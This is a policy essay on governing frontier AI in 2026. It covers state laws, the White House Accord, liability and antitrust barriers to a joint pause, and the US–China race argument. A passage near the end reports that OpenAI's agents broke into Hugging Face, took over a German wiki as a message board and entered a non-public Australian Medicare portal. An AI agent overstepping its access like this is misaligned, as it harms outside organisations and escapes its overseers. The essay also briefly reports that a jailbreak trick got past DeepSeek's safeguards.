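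Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. This turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, since the state's attorney general can sue a company that violates its framework. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

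Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. If staff start using a model on 1 April, the state might not hear about a danger until the end of June, almost three months later.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York still gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and the law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

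The size of the fines matters too. In the earlier example of a promise to stop, delaying cost a company $400 million, and it expected going ahead to cost $300 million. Suppose the law requires the delay and the company's revenue is $50 billion. A European fine could reach $1.5 billion, so the company would do better to wait if it thought the chance of that fine was above 7%. A $1 million fine in California would not change its decision, even if the fine were certain.

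California's law may still be more useful than its fines suggest, because it protects employees who report catastrophic risks and gives officials information they can use to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. But Congress could override the state laws, and Lotz describes a continuing debate in Washington about whether it should.

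### The White House Accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. Quartz (2026) reports that an executive order by President Trump called for government access to new models before release but did not require it.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

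- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment,
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator,
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The original text gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026 each should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

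The accord asks for monitoring during training, earlier than the report California requires at release. But it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and it creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

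The deadlines make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask Meta or Nvidia for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have to explain why. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important. The accord may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which could probably name evaluators they already had.

### Assessing risk when training begins

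During 2026, Amodei's proposals began to target an earlier stage of AI development. In June he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block the release of a model that failed safety tests. He said Anthropic had previously supported transparency laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because rules written in 2023 or 2024 might not have addressed the real dangers.

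By 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted companies to assess the risks every time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his view that the government should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as releases. The government would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The proposal also includes embedded evaluators and a waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that the proposal would set capability thresholds beyond which a developer could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

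Of the proposals that would let frontier development continue, this one comes closest to requiring developers to consider risk before they make breakthroughs. Its main difficulty is deciding when training begins. A company may adjust one model for months and let staff use a slightly different version every week. If each version needs a new assessment, people will start copying the previous assessment. If only large changes require one, a company can avoid assessment by making many small changes.

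Like a safety case before pretraining, the assessment would have to rely on forecasts. It would still be useful if the company had to include a plan for what to do if the forecasts were wrong, for example by naming the result that would lead it to stop the run and the person who would stop it.

The power to block a model also depends on having enough people to examine it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework that would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. If CAISI could examine ten models a year and companies submitted twenty, half could be released without a finished evaluation, and companies would have a reason to submit their models when CAISI was busiest.

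The opposite rule, under which no model may go ahead until officials finish their review, would delay models whenever officials were short of staff. Delay is the safer error if the models are as dangerous as Amodei fears. A reasonable compromise might be a deadline that officials can extend if they give a reason.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. If so, the list of precursors needs revising, but a ban that applied only once a system was clearly superintelligent would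 come after the breakthrough. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton quotes Columbia University professor Steven Cohen, who expects Trump to veto any regulation, and University of Michigan professor Shobita Parthasarathy, who thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

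### How liability could make care pay

Liability law makes a company pay for harm after it happens, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful beforehand. Legislators don't need to know which precaution is best, because the company can compare the cost of each one with the damages it would avoid paying.

Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. If the disaster would do H dollars of harm, the precaution is worth 0.01 × H to society. But a company can't pay more than everything it has, which we can call A. The precaution therefore saves the company only

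0.01 × (H or A, whichever is smaller)

For a company that could pay at most $500 billion, the figures are as follows.

| Harm from the disaster | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion |

Suppose the precaution is to delay a training run for six months, at a cost of $8 billion. In the $10 trillion case, the delay would save society far more than it cost, but the company would lose $3 billion on average by waiting. Economists call a company that can't pay the full damages *judgment-proof*. A startup that could pay only $5 billion has even less reason to wait, because the delay would save it only $50 million in expected damages.

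The incentive also shrinks if victims might lose in court. A 50% chance of winning halves each figure in the right-hand column. Victims may struggle to show which company's model caused the harm, or that the company was negligent, meaning less careful than it reasonably should have been. Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence. In California, defendants can no longer argue in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The European Commission, by contrast, withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Whatever the liability rules, nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

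The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Suppose a careless practice has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. To make the company bear that cost through the smaller accident, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages, because the accident has only a 1% chance of happening.

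This would give companies a strong reason to prevent near misses. But the award would be 100 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the harm or more would be constitutional. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Insurance and shared profits

Compulsory insurance could make a company pay in advance for some of the risk it creates. An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company and charge more for careless training. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this has real potential for frontier AI, but only with supporting policies, such as a requirement to insure against catastrophes and a specialised insurer that the companies own jointly.

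American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. Each must buy $500 million of private insurance for its site, and if an accident exceeds that amount, all of them contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors. But the law limits what operators have to pay beyond that total, and AI insurers would have no long record of accidents to set prices from. A premium that did not depend on a company's conduct would raise its costs without making it more careful.

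A *windfall clause* is a promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits from AI, for example profits above 1% of the world's economic output. It could make racing less attractive before training starts, because the winner would keep less and the losers would have less to fear. With less to fear from losing, the teams would feel less enmity, which in the two-team race model would let the leader take more precautions.

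*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that firms in its model would benefit from promising to share windfall profits under a wide range of conditions, and would make the promise more often when competition was more dangerous. But the promise has to be enforceable when the profits arrive, and by then the winning firm may be rich enough to fight it in court for years.

### When slowing down together is a cartel

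Competition law exists partly to stop rival companies from agreeing to sell less or develop products more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on this, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, including those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A company can be fined up to $100 million, an executive can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can claim three times their losses.

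A good motive is a weak defence in competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society said price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is unreasonable. An AI company that defended a joint pause by blaming the race between developers would be making a similar argument.

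The European Commission has also punished an agreement on technical development. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike an AI pause, which is supposed to make models safer, that agreement made cars dirtier. But the case shows why officials distrust rivals who want to decide together how fast a technology should improve.

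The legal risk depends a great deal on what the companies agree to do.

| Agreement between developers | Likely exposure in the United States |
|---|---|
| Jointly asking the government for a law | Very low, because courts protect petitions to government |
| Sharing safety methods and reports of incidents | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Testing each other's models | Low to moderate, because testers may learn about unreleased products |
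| Adopting a common safety standard | Moderate, especially if it shuts out smaller rivals |
| Dividing research areas among themselves | High |
| Pausing training or delaying releases together | High, because it may count as restricting output |

The agreements that would gain the most time therefore carry the greatest legal risk. Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are legal. The same year, the two federal competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in which they had recognised that it may benefit consumers.

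Companies can also use competition law as an excuse. It doesn't stop a company from pausing alone, sharing most safety research or lobbying with other companies for a compulsory pause, so a company that cites it as the reason for doing none of these probably has other reasons.

Felstead suggests that Congress could copy existing laws on sharing information and joint research. One of these, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research project and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies have notified the government. An exemption for AI safety could work the same way. It should cover only named activities and expire unless Congress renews it, since companies might otherwise use safety meetings to discuss prices.

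The government could also sponsor an agreement. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the president has set up for national defence. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, but a president's signature does not by itself exempt them from antitrust law. They would need a formal exemption before agreeing to a pause at one of those meetings.

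A law that required every developer to pause would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Critics worry that safety rules will entrench the companies that can best afford them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. Leading companies can also afford to help write the rules, which may lead to *regulatory capture*, where a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people.

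The worry is more reasonable because some federal arrangements are secret, and a startup can't prepare for a threshold that only its larger rivals have seen. In August 2026 the largest companies met officials at the White House and accepted a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that smaller developers were unhappy.

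Legislators can protect small companies by exempting them. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's proposal in June would have covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder. Under these rules, the developer with revenue of $100 million would usually pay nothing.

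But an exemption based on money could cover a small team that makes a breakthrough by finding a cheap way to build a dangerous model, just when that team most needs to consider the risk. Liability would also deter this kind of company least. Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability, which makes sense because the computing power needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

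Meta's refusal to sign the European code is some evidence that safety rules don't simply benefit large companies. Amodei's proposal is too, since a power to block training would restrict the leading developers first. However, a leader might accept a slowdown that applied to everyone because it would preserve its lead.

Keeping the field small might make the race safer, since in most of the race models the danger grows with the number of teams. But this is a weak argument for protecting incumbents, because two companies that faced no new rivals would also have more power over their regulator. They could use that power to keep the rules lenient, for example by ensuring that assessments remained due only at release.

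## The objection that a less careful country will win

American law can restrict AI training in California but not in Beijing or Hangzhou. Opponents of a slowdown therefore argue that it would give China the lead in AI.

1. A rival country is close behind the leaders.
2. It will not slow down if they do.
3. It is less careful, or would misuse the lead.
4. So if the leaders hold back, the total risk rises.

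The argument is aimed at slowing down, and leaves the case for early study untouched.

David Sacks raised this objection on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for pacing and the heads of three rival companies agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Sacks and other Silicon Valley figures warned that adversaries without such qualms would catch up. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The dare fits poorly with the warning, since China could catch up just as fast whether a company slowed voluntarily or was required to.

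In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks a country that loses the lead in AI may never regain it. In the Cold War, the United States could close a missile gap by building more missiles. But better AI helps to build better AI, so the leading country would keep pulling away.

Amodei accepts much of this but draws a narrower conclusion. He argued in September that democracies can slow down only as much as the American lead over authoritarian countries allows. If American companies slow down more than that, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

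### How far behind China is

In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. The estimate is rough, and outsiders can't compare the best models on each side because companies keep some to themselves.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, or about six to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, or about three to one, but expected the gap in computing power to be larger.

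Premise 1 is therefore true of models but doubtful for computing power, so the strength of the objection depends heavily on which of the two decides the race.

### Nine times the computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that computing power matters more. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much of it as China and thinks China would need years to catch up. The essay assumes that pacing is good for safety.

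The argument depends on how much faster research goes with more computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and guesses that its research is 1.9 times as fast if the two companies' models are equally capable. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The speed advantage is smaller than the computing advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

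| What the American company does | Its research computing power (Chinese company = 1) | Its research speed (Chinese company = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Uses twice as much as its rival | 2 | 1.4 |
| Matches its rival | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys a 15% compute cap | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the company could still extend its lead while using 43% of its research chips for safety and security. The last row shows the effect of the cap that Larsen and Dean analysed, assuming that both companies used 66% of their computing power for capabilities research before the cap. The Chinese company would catch up by a little over a month each year, so a six-month lead would last more than four years.

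Parrack also thinks the United States could stay ahead in the use of AI even if Chinese models were just as good. Suppose the United States has 9 units of computing power and China has 1, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack suggests this would be enough to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker.

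But some of that American computing power runs Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American leadership in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese developers a platform for spreading their models.

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If four equal Chinese companies merged their research, they would have 4 units of computing power against the leading American company's 3.5, and the American company would lose its advantage in speed. American companies could pool theirs too, but they would need help with competition law.

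Another is that export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, might fail during the slowdown. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes American policy as standing between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly. A slowdown that is feasible at nine to one might not be at three to one, so any plan based on Parrack's argument needs the controls to last as long as the slowdown.

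The United States might also lose its lead by accident. If officials think the lead is nine months but it is six, they could use up all of it before noticing. They would be wise to leave a margin for error and to check China's progress often enough to speed up again in time.

Parrack also claims that pacing might not slow development at all, because haste causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The claim is plausible, but the evidence comes from one company, and a slower company could have accidents too.

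If American research were already 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the American lead should grow by nearly six months every year, yet Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier. Chips may matter less than Parrack thinks, or they may have only recently begun to matter this much. Or Chinese companies may be making up the difference by copying.

### What followers take from the leader

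A Chinese developer can train its model on an American model's answers, learn from published methods or steal unpublished ones. Lifland and colleagues point out that a slowdown in the United States would therefore slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

Suppose the United States leads by L months and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the United States stops completely, China catches up in L months. If it continues at half speed, China catches up in 2L months. In both cases, the United States has lost L months of progress by the time China catches up, which is Amodei's limit.

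Now suppose a share q of China's progress depends on copying, and falls in proportion when the United States slows down. The United States can then delay its own progress, before losing the lead, by

L / (1 − q)

| Share of China's progress that depends on copying | Longest delay with a 6-month lead | Longest delay with a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 9 months |
| One third | 9 months | 13.5 months |
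| Half | 12 months | 18 months |
| Two thirds | 18 months | 27 months |

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research. With a lead of six to nine months, American companies couldn't gain that much time alone unless China depended heavily on copying them or had too few chips to keep up.

Nobody has measured q. Some copying seems to happen on a large scale. Tokenfeed reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models. The formula also leaves out delays, since a copier may keep using old American results for a while, and it assumes that Chinese companies would not replace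 copying with more research of their own.

Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights or secrets, and that frontier companies are not on track to stop a government from doing so. If a developer races ahead without securing its weights, China may benefit from its work, so time spent on security protects the lead as well as the public.

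### Whether China would slow down

In September, Berkowitz found no sign of similar alarm in China. Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* a collective fatalism in the industry that if the technology can be invented, somebody will eventually invent it. Martin thinks this makes an indefinite pause look impractical to the companies.

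But China may not be running the same race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that a shortage of resources and government priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building artificial general intelligence, but according to Brookings, Chinese policymakers have a different approach. Chinese companies also have far less to spend. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

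This is only partly evidence of restraint. A developer without enough chips has to compete on something other than capability, and might join the race for the most capable model if it could buy more chips.

Chinese leaders have publicly asked for cooperation. At a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July, Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards. These statements are weak evidence that China would slow down, because a country that is behind has a reason to want the country ahead to accept rules.

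Premise 2 combines the claim that China won't slow down just because American companies do with the claim that it wouldn't slow down even in return for a verified American slowdown. The first is probably true, but no one knows whether the second is, because Washington hasn't offered such a trade. Opponents of pacing need both claims to rule out an agreement.

### How careful Chinese developers are

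The best recent evidence is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) by Tse, Galeev and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. The framework covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. It recommends stricter danger thresholds for these than for models that stay on a company's servers, because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or see what people do with it.

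Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones.

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk stays acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards.
- **Yellow:** it releases the model in stages or only to approved users.
- **Red:** it suspends the release while it evaluates the model again.

Some of the advice applies before training, when a team can still change its plans easily. The developer should estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, and use the estimate to choose the model's size. It should also filter hazardous material out of the training data, because a user can't reactivate knowledge the model never acquired.

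Z.AI has followed some of this advice. It released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The document has serious gaps for anyone worried about a race to superintelligence. It contains recommendations rather than promises, and it leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that danger worse. An earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab does set limits for loss of control.

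A second report that month, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), had wider support. Its contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Baidu and MiniMax, along with Chinese institutes and foreign experts, but DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not listed. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, Qiao and colleagues want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. But the report doesn't represent the position of any company or country, and it leaves out military AI, which many American officials fear most.

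Together these documents show that people inside Chinese AI companies take catastrophic risk seriously enough to write about it in detail, but not that a Chinese company would give up a profitable model. Some evidence also points the other way. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing body, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The testers work for a rival government, and Chinese models have changed since then.

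The record of the leading American companies weakens the comparison. Parrack reports that over the summer, besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Australian portal of Medicare statistics. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but the objection compares China with a United States that is racing, and American companies are least careful when they race.

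Premise 3 could also be true because a government might use a careful, obedient model to control its own population or threaten its neighbours, and no developer's safety framework would prevent this.

### When holding back raises the risk

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only for some values of the risks. Let r₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the United States races, r₁ the chance if it slows down and stays ahead, and r₂ the chance if it slows down and China overtakes it. If r₂ is greater than r₁, slowing down raises the total risk only if the chance that China overtakes is greater than

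(r₀ − r₁) / (r₂ − r₁)

| Risk if the US races | Risk if it slows and leads | Risk if it slows and China leads | Slowing down is worse if China's chance of overtaking exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 18% | 40% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 100%, so never |

The second row describes someone who expects little from extra safety research. The third describes someone who thinks a Chinese company in the lead would be about as dangerous as an American one in a race. People who mainly fear loss of control will often be close to the third row, because an uncontrollable AI endangers everyone wherever it was built, while those who mainly fear the Chinese government will put r₂ much higher.

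In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It isn't clear how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these. But Bauschard does agree with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

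Brose's claim that a lost lead is lost forever is a good reason not to fall behind, but it gives a country that is already ahead little reason to develop AI as fast as possible. If better AI always widens the gap, then the United States, which is ahead and has far more chips, could slow down somewhat and still pull away.

### A short lead as a reason to negotiate

The AI Futures Project assumes the same short lead as Sacks but reaches the opposite conclusion. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The table of delays shows that if it took ten years, the United States could not wait that long alone under any plausible amount of copying. The United States therefore needs an agreement with China, and the shorter its lead, the sooner it has to start negotiating.

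Lifland thinks an early American pause would help talks with China by showing that the United States is serious. If the talks failed, he would also try to slow China down to gain time for safety work. Lifland and colleagues accept that domestic rules may have to come first, but want them to become international as early as possible.

Opponents can reply that a pause gives away some of the United States' bargaining power. China might welcome the pause, talk for a year and use the time to catch up. Parrack's figures weaken this objection, because the United States would keep its chips during the talks and could resume work. The objection would be harder to answer if export controls were part of the deal.

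Those controls help preserve the lead but make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating on safety. In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028 and argued that the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it has defended its advantage in computing power. Before the September summit, however, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing, and expected it to tighten its controls further.

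### What the two governments have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected a protocol to keep advanced models away from groups other than governments.

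The US and China went further when Xi visited Washington in September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

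A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. But the hotline doesn't require anyone to assess a risk, delay a training run or admit an inspector. The US and the Soviet Union opened theirs in 1963 but didn't sign their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles until 1972.

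The White House does not seem to want the dialogue to lead to anything similar. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that could stifle AI. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese account of the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open.

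The two governments could make the channel more useful without agreeing to slow down. They could agree on what counts as an incident, such as a model getting into computers in the other country without permission, and set a deadline for reporting one. Each government would then have a record of how honestly the other reports its accidents, which it would need before trusting the other's promise to stop a training run.
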